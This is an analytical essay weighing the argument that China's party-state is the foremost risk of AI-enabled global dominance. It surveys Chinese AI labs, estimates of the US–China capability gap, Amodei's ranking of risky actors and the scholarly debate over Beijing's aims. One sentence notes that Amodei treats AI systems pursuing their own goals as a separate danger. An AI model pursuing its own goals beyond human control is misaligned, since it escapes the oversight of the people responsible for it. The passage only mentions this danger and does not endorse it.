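# The case that China's party-state is the foremost risk of AI-enabled global dominance

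## What does a reader need to know about China's party-state and advanced AI?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Some American security writers, officials and AI executives argue that the Chinese Communist Party is the actor most likely to use that technology to make its rule at home permanent and to dominate other countries. To weigh their argument, a reader needs to know how the Party governs, who builds AI in China and how capable that AI is. The reader also needs to know what each writer means by "AGI" and "dominance", because the definitions vary.

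### The Party, the government and the army

China is a party-state, meaning that the Chinese Communist Party (the Party) directs the government, the courts, the army and, when it chooses, companies. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, quotes the Party's constitution, under which the Party "exercises overall leadership over all areas of endeavor in every part of the country". In practice, a Party hierarchy runs alongside the government's from Beijing down to small towns. At every level the Party official outranks the government official, so a province's Party secretary outranks its governor.

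The Party has about 100 million members, or 7% of the population. They are led by a Central Committee of 205, a Politburo of about two dozen and a Politburo Standing Committee of seven, which makes the most important decisions. The seven also hold the leading posts elsewhere in the system. One is the premier, who runs the ministries, another heads the legislature, and a third heads the body that investigates Party members for corruption. A separate Party commission oversees the courts, the prosecutors, the police and the main civilian intelligence service. China has no court or parliament independent of the Party that could overrule it.

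Since 2012, Xi Jinping has been General Secretary of the Party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the armed forces. He has also been President since 2013. Foreigners usually call him by that title, though it carries the least power of the three. He broke with custom by taking third five-year terms in 2022 and 2023, and observers widely expect him to take a fourth as Party leader in 2027, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

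The People's Liberation Army (PLA) formally serves the Party, not the country. Xi has purged so many senior officers since 2023 that by October 2026 the Central Military Commission had only two members, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, whose duties include military discipline. If China fields powerful military AI soon, both men will be on the commission that commands it.

### The companies that build the models

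Most of the leading Chinese developers are private companies, and their backgrounds vary widely. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, ByteDance owns TikTok, Alibaba made its name in online shopping, and Moonshot is a start-up known for its Kimi models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts China's dozens of developers with the American frontier, where the competition is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

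DeepSeek's finances give some idea of what "private" means here. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it from his hedge fund until 2026. When the company first took outside money, in June, Liang put in 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) himself and kept control, as Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. A second round in October raised about $16 billion. State-owned investors supplied some 27% of that money, up from 2% in June, according to figures from The Information, an American technology publication, cited in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Company registration records list China Mobile and China Telecom, both state-owned, among the new backers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

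Across both rounds, the state's share is about 19%, well below the 42% from technology companies. But shareholdings are a poor guide to the Party's power over a company. The Party directs the police who could arrest a founder and the courts that would hear the case. It also has a department that works to win over private business, and another that controls the management of industry associations and chambers of commerce, according to the Congressional Research Service. A Chinese AI company can be privately owned and still be in no position to refuse an order from the Party.

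### Some terms

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The developer sets these numbers by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, which is called training. Training and running a model both take compute, meaning processing power from specialised chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 chips, and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. This demand for chips is why the United States is interested in export controls, the legal limits on selling chips and chipmaking machines abroad.

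A frontier model is at or near the highest level of capability reached so far, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one today. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many Chinese developers release their models this way, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed and sell access. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

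Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) require AGI to match the most competent humans, and they use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond that level. They note that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, has repeatedly told investors that AGI is his aim.

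Decisive AI means AI so far ahead of rivals' that its owner could overpower them or impose terms on them. AGI is a level of capability, so a country can reach it without having decisive AI, as would happen if a rival reached it in the same month. People often assume that AGI brings decisive AI. CSIS, for example, describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will begin a "hundred-year dynasty", which follows only if being first also means staying far ahead.

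### A short chronology

- **July 2017:** China's cabinet, the State Council, publishes a national AI plan with the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **October 2022:** The US government restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines needed to make them.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that comes close to the best American ones, and the shock soon takes about $1 trillion off the value of American technology stocks.
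- **Late 2026:** American companies hold the frontier and Chinese developers follow some months behind, short of chips and under American accusations of copying.

China's AI build-up initially combined state planning and heavy investment with very little regulation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Officials had seen a similar approach work in 5G telecoms, where Huawei and ZTE had advanced a long way.

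### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a similar answer with a method borrowed from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties from the results of many models on many tasks, then finds when an American model first reached the Chinese model's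 ability. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in spring 2026, about eight months behind American models.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private test of rewriting software from one programming language into another, which DeepSeek could not have prepared for, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, so some suspicion is fair, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

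*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a performance gap of around 3%, and a Stanford report earlier that year gave 2.7%. These figures can be consistent with a lag of eight months, because where the best models all score above 95%, their scores can differ by only a few points.

It is less clear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. By Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models from any country have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was well below the newest frontier models at cyberattack tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag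 could reach nine months, partly because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. In September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, and China's foreign ministry called the charge "groundless". *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also gives an industry analyst's explanation for the narrowing gap, which is that Chinese developers had less compute and so found more efficient ways to do the same calculations. Both explanations could be true. A US lead of four to nine months seems a reasonable estimate for 2026, though these comparisons cover released models and provide little evidence about what either side keeps in-house.

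### Why a small lead might not stay small

The argument that a seven-month lead in AI could be enough to build an empire starts from the fact that AI research is itself intellectual work. If AI systems can do a good part of that work, better systems will do better research, which will produce still better systems. Suppose one country leads by seven months and is first to build a model that makes its research ten times faster. In the seven months before its rival builds the same model, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 months, or nearly six years, at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback loop are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents now do a crucial share of AI engineering.

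The result depends almost entirely on that factor of ten. If the model makes research only one and a half times faster, the same seven months yield ten and a half months of progress, and the rival is still close behind. Doubters expect a speedup nearer the lower figure, or think a high one would matter less than it seems. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, and new inventions must still go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. The follower can also copy some of the leader's software advances through spying or distillation, so it need not repeat all of the leader's work. Nobody has settled the question. A large speedup would put China further behind while it remains the follower, as it is now, but would extend its lead if it got ahead.

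### Three outcomes that people run together

Warnings about Chinese AI often move between three quite different outcomes, and evidence for one of them can pass for evidence of another.

Entrenchment means making a regime very hard to remove or reform in its own country. In November 2022 crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. An AI system that read every private message as it was sent and picked out the likely organisers might have kept those crowds from forming. The Party would not need to be ahead of the United States to use AI this way, since a model a year or two behind the frontier might be enough. Doing so need not give Beijing any new power over other countries.

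Dominance of East Asia would fall short of global dominance. In one scenario, China blockades Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims, and AI-guided drones and missiles make the surrounding sea too dangerous for American ships. Taiwan gives in, and Japan, South Korea and the Philippines start to seek Beijing's approval for their foreign policies. China would need a military edge near its own coast, where geography already helps it. The United States would have suffered a terrible defeat, but it would still have its nuclear weapons and its allies elsewhere, and China could not dictate American laws.

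Global dominance, the ability of one state to impose its will on all other major powers, requires getting past those nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that very advanced AI could find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. If only China had such a system, it could threaten the United States without fear of retaliation, and could then set terms for Washington as well as Taipei. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could thwart these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. This is the only one of the three outcomes that requires decisive AI, and the one that the phrase "AI-enabled global dominance" properly describes.

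## Who argues that China is the foremost risk, and what is the argument?

The fullest statement of the case comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI model, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

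A government that owned such a system could direct huge swarms of armed drones, read all the world's electronic messages, tailor propaganda to each citizen and get better strategic advice than any human could give. Amodei thinks that if one country's military had these capabilities and no other country had an equivalent, the others would be like mice at war with humans.

He then ranks the actors who might misuse it. He worries about those with the most access to AI, the most political power to start from or a history of repression, and he puts them in this order:

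1. The Chinese Communist Party. China is second to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. The Party already runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the region of Xinjiang.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI. Amodei wants them armed with it. But AI tools need so few human operators that a government could get round the safeguards that stop it turning its army and spies on its own people.
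3. Non-democratic countries with large data centres. Their governments could seize the chips and run frontier models on them, though they could not develop such models themselves.
4. AI companies, his own included. They have the models, the expertise and in some cases daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Amodei does not weight his three criteria. He himself says the United States has better access to AI than China, and few people would say that the US government starts with less power than China's. He ranks the Party first because of its record of repression and because China has no equivalent of the safeguards that democracies normally have. His argument depends very little on what the Party wants. He says he bears China no animus and that it is simply the country that best combines AI skill, autocracy and surveillance.

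*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this reasoning strange because Amodei also says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. The objection is fair, since most of his evidence about the Party concerns its entrenchment at home, and he offers little proof that it has designs on other countries. But he could reply that an autocracy with a decisive advantage from AI would be dangerous to its neighbours whatever its earlier aims.

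### How the argument spread in Washington

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after. He thought a lead of one to three years could be militarily decisive, that Chinese spies could easily steal American AI companies' secrets, and that Washington would end up running a national AI project.

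Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. This was its top recommendation that year, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security risks of trade with China.

The Commission returned to AI in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, with a chapter on "China's Bid to Control the AI Stack", meaning everything from chips to models. It found that the PLA is seeking advanced Nvidia chips for "intelligentised warfare", the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command and logistics (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). It also found that China's shortage of compute is "substantial", largely because of American export controls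 (Stan, *US report*, 2026). The PLA's pursuit of Nvidia chips shows that it has ambitions for AI, but also that China cannot make chips as good.

The AI measures that Radio Free Asia's Chinese service highlighted from the 2026 report are more modest than a Manhattan Project. One would require independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models before Americans use them in critical infrastructure. Another would make chip exporters certify that sales to China do not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

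Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, says more about motive. In his 2025 statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he said that the Party "seeks run-the-table dominance" over the most critical technologies and supply chains. He cited "dual circulation", a strategy for making China self-sufficient while other countries come to depend on Chinese goods, and Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". This is good evidence that Beijing wants economic leverage, but weaker evidence that it wants to rule other countries, since a government can want its rivals to depend on its rare earths without wanting to govern them.

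By 2026 the argument was common among American politicians. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* that in June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead, and that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described China's release of open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on it.

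### The argument as five premises

None of these authors sets out every step. Put together, the argument that China is the foremost risk of AI-enabled global dominance needs five premises:

1. The Party aims to dominate other countries.
2. It would use AI to do so without much restraint.
3. It could get decisive AI before anyone else.
4. That lead would give it power worldwide.
5. No other actor scores as high on all of these.

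| | Party seeks dominance | Unrestrained use of AI | Could get decisive AI first | Lead gives worldwide power | Greater risk than other actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Barely argued | Yes | Yes, especially if sold chips | Yes | Yes, among human actors |
| Anthropic | Seeks to lead in AI | Yes | Mostly warns of near-parity | Sway over rules, markets and the military balance | Compared with other regimes only |
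| Chhabra | Yes, in technology | Partly | Could close the gap with American chips | Power to shape the world order | Not argued |
| Economic and Security Review Commission | Yes, in technology | Military uses | Held back by chips | Implied in 2024 | Not argued |
| Aschenbrenner | Assumed | Yes | Yes, by theft and fast building | Yes | Partly |

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In the good one, Washington has tightened its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In the bad one, Chinese models are "only a few months behind", the PLA and Chinese industry have adopted them quickly, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread through poorer countries.

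Anthropic's introduction to the paper mentions China "even overtaking America", but China never does so in the paper's bad scenario. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. So its bad outcome is a stronger China with more influence abroad, which is serious for American policy but far short of global dominance.

As evidence of a lack of restraint, Anthropic cites the Party's use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang, its hacking of foreign governments and companies, and the PLA's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It adds that only three of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. This figure shows that Chinese companies were lax about safety, not that their government is willing to use AI to dominate others.

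Proponents of this argument also want export controls, which would weaken it if they succeeded. The better the controls work, the less likely China is to take the lead in AI, and the weaker the case that it is the foremost risk. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. On those figures, China would struggle to take the lead unless Washington let it have the chips.

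Kyle Chan, a China analyst, told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and a race to AGI. Chan and others doubt that it does. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that China's factories could give it an advantage in industrial AI even if controls on training compute succeed.

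The first four premises must all hold, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of all four at about 24% (0.7⁴). That is a terrible risk, and larger than most people would accept from any technology, but politicians usually state the conclusion with much more confidence than 24%.

These sources give the least attention to comparing the Party with other actors. The Commission can hardly make that comparison, because Congress asked it to study only China. Anthropic calls the Party the regime "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism", a comparison that leaves out elected governments and AI companies. Amodei includes both, but he treats AI systems that pursue their own goals separately, so his ranking does not show whether he thinks the Party is a greater danger than an AI that nobody controls.

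### Most likely to try, most likely to succeed, worst if it succeeds

"Foremost risk" could mean the actor most likely to try for global dominance, the one most likely to succeed, or the one whose success would be worst. A proper ranking needs all three, because expected harm is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and the damage if it does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Party has a 30% chance of trying to use AI to dominate the world and a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries. Suppose also that some future American government has only a 5% chance of trying but, because it has more chips and better models, a 60% chance of succeeding if it does. Each then has a 3% chance of achieving dominance, so which is the greater risk depends entirely on whose rule would be worse. People who agree about both countries' chips and models could still disagree about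 that.

Amodei's evidence about surveillance and the Uyghurs is relevant to how bad the Party's rule would be and, to a lesser extent, whether it would seek global dominance. It does not help establish whether the Party would succeed, and the evidence about compute favours the United States. He ranks democracies second among the risks because their safeguards make an attempt less likely, though he adds that some of those safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. If they eroded much further in the United States, his reasoning might rank that country first.

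### Who gains from the argument?

Three of the five statements in the table come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the conclusion. It wants Washington to close loopholes in the chip controls, make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and promote American AI abroad. All of this would hurt Chinese developers, who undercut Anthropic on price. Quartz described Amodei's essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the research firm Rhodium Group complains of "tech barons" whose manifestos assume a responsibility to shape society's course.

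Other companies have used China to argue for lighter regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that competition from China was a reason to override state AI laws and let American companies train on copyrighted work. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that people who say China will jump ahead if America slows itself down are "absolutely correct".

Amodei's solution is to hold China back while America takes more care. In a September 2026 essay, he called on the AI industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up, according to ABC News. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

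The Commission is not neutral either. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the Commission's stance on China as generally hardline. When the Commission called for an AGI programme in 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon.

Chip sellers have the opposite interest. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre chips in China in the third quarter of 2026 before it stopped shipping them, according to Stan. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei and that the United States is better off if Chinese developers depend on American technology. Some $10 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China when Huang told Congress on 1 December that the company had broken no trade laws, according to *The China syndrome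 threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Amodei compares selling chips to China to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

Talk of an AI race suits both sides of the chip question. Flynn (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 on how to make sure that America "wins the global AI race". Flynn spoke for ITI, a trade body whose 80 members include both chipmakers and leading AI developers. Both sides include people with money at stake, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

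### Where the race story came from

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, was writing about talk of an AI race before most politicians took it up. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that such talk is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes governments suspicious of one another, discourages caution and can start one. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Americans had spread the idea of a race to superintelligence with little evidence that Beijing was racing. He thought Chinese policy put far more weight on using AI throughout the economy.

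This helps explain why so many people in Washington came to believe in the race at about the same time. It cannot show that they are wrong, because people often come to true beliefs for bad reasons. Beijing also contributed to that belief with its 2017 AI plan.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, disputes seven of the assumptions behind Anthropic's scenarios. One is that the contest will be decided in the next two years. It notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date is now 2028. Anthropic could answer that it expects the technology to arrive by 2028, which does not strictly contradict the earlier forecast. But if the deadline moves back each year, the argument is hard to refute.

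Some of the argument can be tested. Anthropic predicts that the American lead could reach 12 to 24 months if Washington tightens its controls. If Washington does so and the gap in 2028 is still about seven months, chips matter less than Anthropic believes. Chinese budgets, military purchases and orders to AI companies would be better evidence of the Party's aims than statements by American executives.

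The sincerity of people who make this argument is easier to judge, because they sometimes give up business to act on it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and lost customers as a result. A slowdown that bound Anthropic as well as its rivals would cost it much more. But sincere people can still be mistaken, particularly about how their own industry compares with a foreign government. Someone who works for neither would need to make that comparison, applying Amodei's criteria to the Party, the American government and the AI companies alike.

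## Does the Party seek global dominance or its own survival?

The AI executives who call China the foremost risk say little to support their first premise, that the Party aims to dominate other countries. Scholars of Chinese foreign policy have debated it for years, mostly without mentioning AI. One camp argues that the Party has long planned to replace the United States as the world's leading power. The other argues that the Party worries mainly about staying in power and wants little from other countries beyond trade, respect for its borders and silence about its politics.

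### The case for a plan

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, makes the most detailed case that the Party has a plan. *The long game* (Doshi, 2021) draws on a database he built of memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior Party officials, some of them from bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The Party ranks its pronouncements, with a "line" above a "guideline" and a guideline above a "policy", so he could follow the most authoritative ones from year to year. To call something a grand strategy, he required evidence of it in authoritative texts, in institutions capable of carrying it out and in China's actions.

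Doshi's theory is that a leading power controls other countries by forcing them, rewarding them or persuading them that it has a right to lead. A rising power first weakens that control, which he calls "blunting", and then builds its own. It does both in its own region before trying them worldwide. Beijing moves from one stage to the next when it changes its mind about how strong and threatening the United States is.

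By 1991 the Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse had convinced Beijing that America was its main threat, and Doshi finds that China worked to blunt American power from then until 2008. It put off buying aircraft carriers and invested in mines, submarines and missiles that could keep the American navy at a distance. It joined regional organisations partly to stall them. The 2008 financial crisis made America look weaker, so China began building its own influence through carriers, a development bank of its own and the Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure. Doshi thinks the effort went global after Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016.

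If it succeeded by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic, American forces might have left Japan and South Korea, and Beijing would rule Taiwan. China would lead in technologies from AI to quantum computing and have military bases around the world. Outside Asia, Doshi expects "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world, which might gradually spread to industrial countries. That would be a huge change, but not global dominance.

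Daniel Tobin reached a similar view in his 2020 testimony to the Economic and Security Review Commission, arguing that Xi's announcement of a "new era" should have ended American debate about Beijing's ambitions. *The World That China Wants (Part I)*, a post on the history and strategy blog The Scholar's Stage, made the testimony one of its first two recommendations on what China wants.

Reviewers have found Doshi more convincing on Asia than on the world. In *China's Grand Strategy*, Oriana Skylar Mastro (2022) thought he argued his case well for 1989 to 2016 but called his global claim "contestable". She noted that China had set up its own forums with African and Central Asian countries by 2001, when Doshi says it was still only blunting American power. She also doubted that anyone had planned the sequence. In her reading, China built up power so that it could decide later how to use it.

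Ethan Paul (2021), in *What Biden’s Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, accepted Doshi's general framework but found the evidence for the global phase "comparatively thin". Xi has said that China will become a leading country in national strength and international influence. Paul replied that this does not make China the only superpower, or show that it wants to be.

### The case for limited aims

The main challenge to this view is *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), an article in International Security. It quotes Aaron Friedberg, who advised Vice President Dick Cheney, as an example of the conventional wisdom. Friedberg wrote that Beijing is trying to replace the United States as the leading economic and technological nation and as the strongest power in East Asia. Even he was describing a goal of worldwide leadership in technology but military primacy in only one region.

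Kang and colleagues used software to analyse hundreds of speeches by Xi and 12,000 articles from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, and Qiushi, its policy magazine. They focused on three phrases: "struggle", "the East is rising and the West is declining" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China's aims are unambiguous, enduring and limited, and that its leaders care mostly about the regime's stability, the country's borders and foreign trade.

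*What China Doesn't Want* (2025), their shorter essay for Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi mentioned the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, most often alongside words such as engagement, cooperation and development. The authors also closely read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers and found none that expressed a wish to be a hegemon, a power that sets the rules for everyone else. The line about the rising East, which worries many people in Washington, appeared in only 32 People's Daily articles.

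Those who doubt that the Party seeks global dominance have stronger evidence from China's behaviour than from its leaders' speeches. The Qing dynasty, which ruled until 1912, held about 13 million square kilometres at its height. China today has 9.4 million, and Beijing does not ask for the rest back. It gave up the peak of Mount Baekdu and some 500 square kilometres nearby to settle its border with North Korea in the 1960s, and it signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. China's claim to most of the South China Sea appeared on an official map in 1948, before the Party took power.

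The same journal printed four critical letters a year later. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objected that speeches show what China says it wants. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing prefers when it attacks America (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*). Such a search would miss, for example, the complaint in China's May 2025 national security white paper that "some countries" have launched tariff, trade and technology wars against China.

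Denials are weak evidence in any case. Suppose the two readings start out equally likely, and that a Party with limited aims would deny wanting hegemony perhaps 95% of the time, while one that secretly wanted it might deny it 85% of the time. A denial should then raise the probability of limited aims only from 50% to about 53% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85)). Few conquerors have announced in advance that they wanted to rule their neighbours. Imperial Japan talked about a "co-prosperity sphere", as a reader pointed out under a post, also called *What Does China Want?*, in the newsletter Pekingnology.

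Pekingnology argues that analysts should not treat China's friendly statements as lies and its hostile ones as the truth. The Party teaches the peaceful message in schools and repeats it on the evening news, which makes it harder to contradict later. This gives some reason to believe the message, though probably not a strong one, because the Party also owns the media it would use to explain a change of course, as it did when it gave up its Covid lockdowns after years of praising them.

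### The same slogans, read both ways

Both camps quote the same slogans, such as "national rejuvenation", Xi's term for recovering from the century in which foreign powers defeated China and carved it up. Doshi takes it to mean restoring China to the top of the world's hierarchy by 2049, and he can cite Chinese scholars who say that it requires approaching or surpassing the United States. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, see in it the pride and resentment of a country that still thinks of itself as an underdog. The Party has said explicitly that rejuvenation requires unification with Taiwan, but what else it requires abroad is open to argument.

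Xi's "community of common destiny" is even vaguer. His officials usually translate it as the unobjectionable "community with a shared future for mankind." Doshi treats it, along with the Belt and Road, as an anchor of a Chinese-led order in which loans, ports and trade give Beijing a hold over other governments. Kang and colleagues make no such inference from Xi's talk of reforming world governance. They point out that the Global Governance Initiative he proposed in September 2025 promises to preserve the UN-centered system. Doshi could answer that a country may come to lead an institution from inside it. But Mastro reasonably asks why a government bent on replacing the existing order would put so much work into the UN.

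The phrase "great changes unseen in a century" spread rapidly through Chinese publications after December 2017. Doshi reads it as a sign that China has an opportunity to overtake America. The Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century* introduces a discussion among six Chinese scholars, who agreed that the West was weakening but differed widely on how hard it would be for China to guide what came next.

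Kang and colleagues write that Xi has used the line about the rising East since 2021, but *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* reports finding no public source that directly and unambiguously quotes him using it. A slogan that has to please officials, schoolchildren and foreign ministers will probably be too vague to settle a dispute about strategy, so what China builds, buys and demands is better evidence.

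### Regime security

Scobell and He think both the Party's caution and its aggression come from fear for its own rule. The 2025 white paper describes "political security", meaning the Party's authority and hold on power, as the core of national security. Chinese leaders believe the United States wants to break up their country and end Party rule, but they fear the anger of their own people most. They feel fairly safe for now but worry about the coming decades, which is one reason they write so many long-term plans.

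This way of thinking took its current form in 2014, when Xi announced a "comprehensive national security" concept that extended "security" to the economy, culture and technology. The political scientist Sheena Greitens has argued that it also moved the Party towards preventing threats from emerging. Prevention is more demanding than defence because a government can always imagine another threat.

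Jessica Chen Weiss, another political scientist, explained what this means for foreign policy in a 2019 essay about a world made safe for autocracy. In Kaiser Kuo's (2025) summary, from a podcast also called *What Does China Want?*, Beijing wants a world in which its own system can survive but does not deliberately try to spread that system. Mastro agrees with Weiss that China is not promoting autocracy, and says that most of its current efforts go into countering American support for democracy and human rights. These efforts can still harm people elsewhere, because a dictator who no longer fears sanctions or UN criticism is safer whether or not Beijing meant to help.

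### How far would a frightened regime reach?

Security scholar Denny Roy accepts that survival may be the Party's first priority but argues in Asia Times that this should not reassure anyone. He says Mao Zedong entered the Korean War in 1950 largely because he feared that his new regime would not survive the political pressure of an American ally on its border. He sees China's construction on disputed land in Bhutan as partly a punishment for sheltering Tibetan refugees. When Australia asked for an investigation into the origins of Covid, Beijing retaliated through trade. In each case, domestic political worries led China to put pressure on other countries.

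China's efforts to secure its supplies follow the same pattern. China imports more crude oil and coal than any other country, and much of its trade passes through narrow straits where America and its friends are strong. Zenobia Chan's *The Defensive Aggressor* (2026) describes how Beijing summoned executives from Maersk and MSC after American pressure pushed a Hong Kong company out of ports at the Panama Canal and the two shipping giants temporarily took them over. Beijing thought it was protecting its trade routes, but the rest of the world saw coercion. Chan, who co-wrote *What Does China Want?*, still thinks that China's goals are stable. But she says that its tools are expanding, and that its search for stability will have global consequences because its economy is so large.

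This brings the two camps closer than their titles suggest. They mostly agree that China bullies its neighbours and is getting better at it. One letter about the article by Kang and colleagues says that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it now acts more often and takes greater risks. Roy similarly argues that China's territorial claims have hardly grown, because they were already vast, but that it now enforces them harder.

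None of this amounts to global dominance. Roy's own fear for most of the region is "Finlandization", in which a country stays independent but lets a powerful neighbour veto some of its policies, as Finland did with the Soviet Union. A veto over Bhutan's policy on Tibetans is far less than control over American policy. Coercion does not always work on smaller countries either. Australia sold China about a third of its exports in 2020 but still held out against Chinese pressure, and in 2021 it joined AUKUS, a pact with the United States and Britain to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. In *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (2026), Kang and colleagues add that a country of China's size forces others to adjust whether or not it is trying to change the world order.

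Still, the pursuit of regime security has no obvious limit. If the Party feels threatened because a rich, powerful democracy exists and Chinese people can see it, then no border treaty will make the Party safe, and only a weaker or more obedient America would. For now the Party has to live with that insecurity because it can't end it without doing itself unacceptable harm.

### Would limited aims stay limited?

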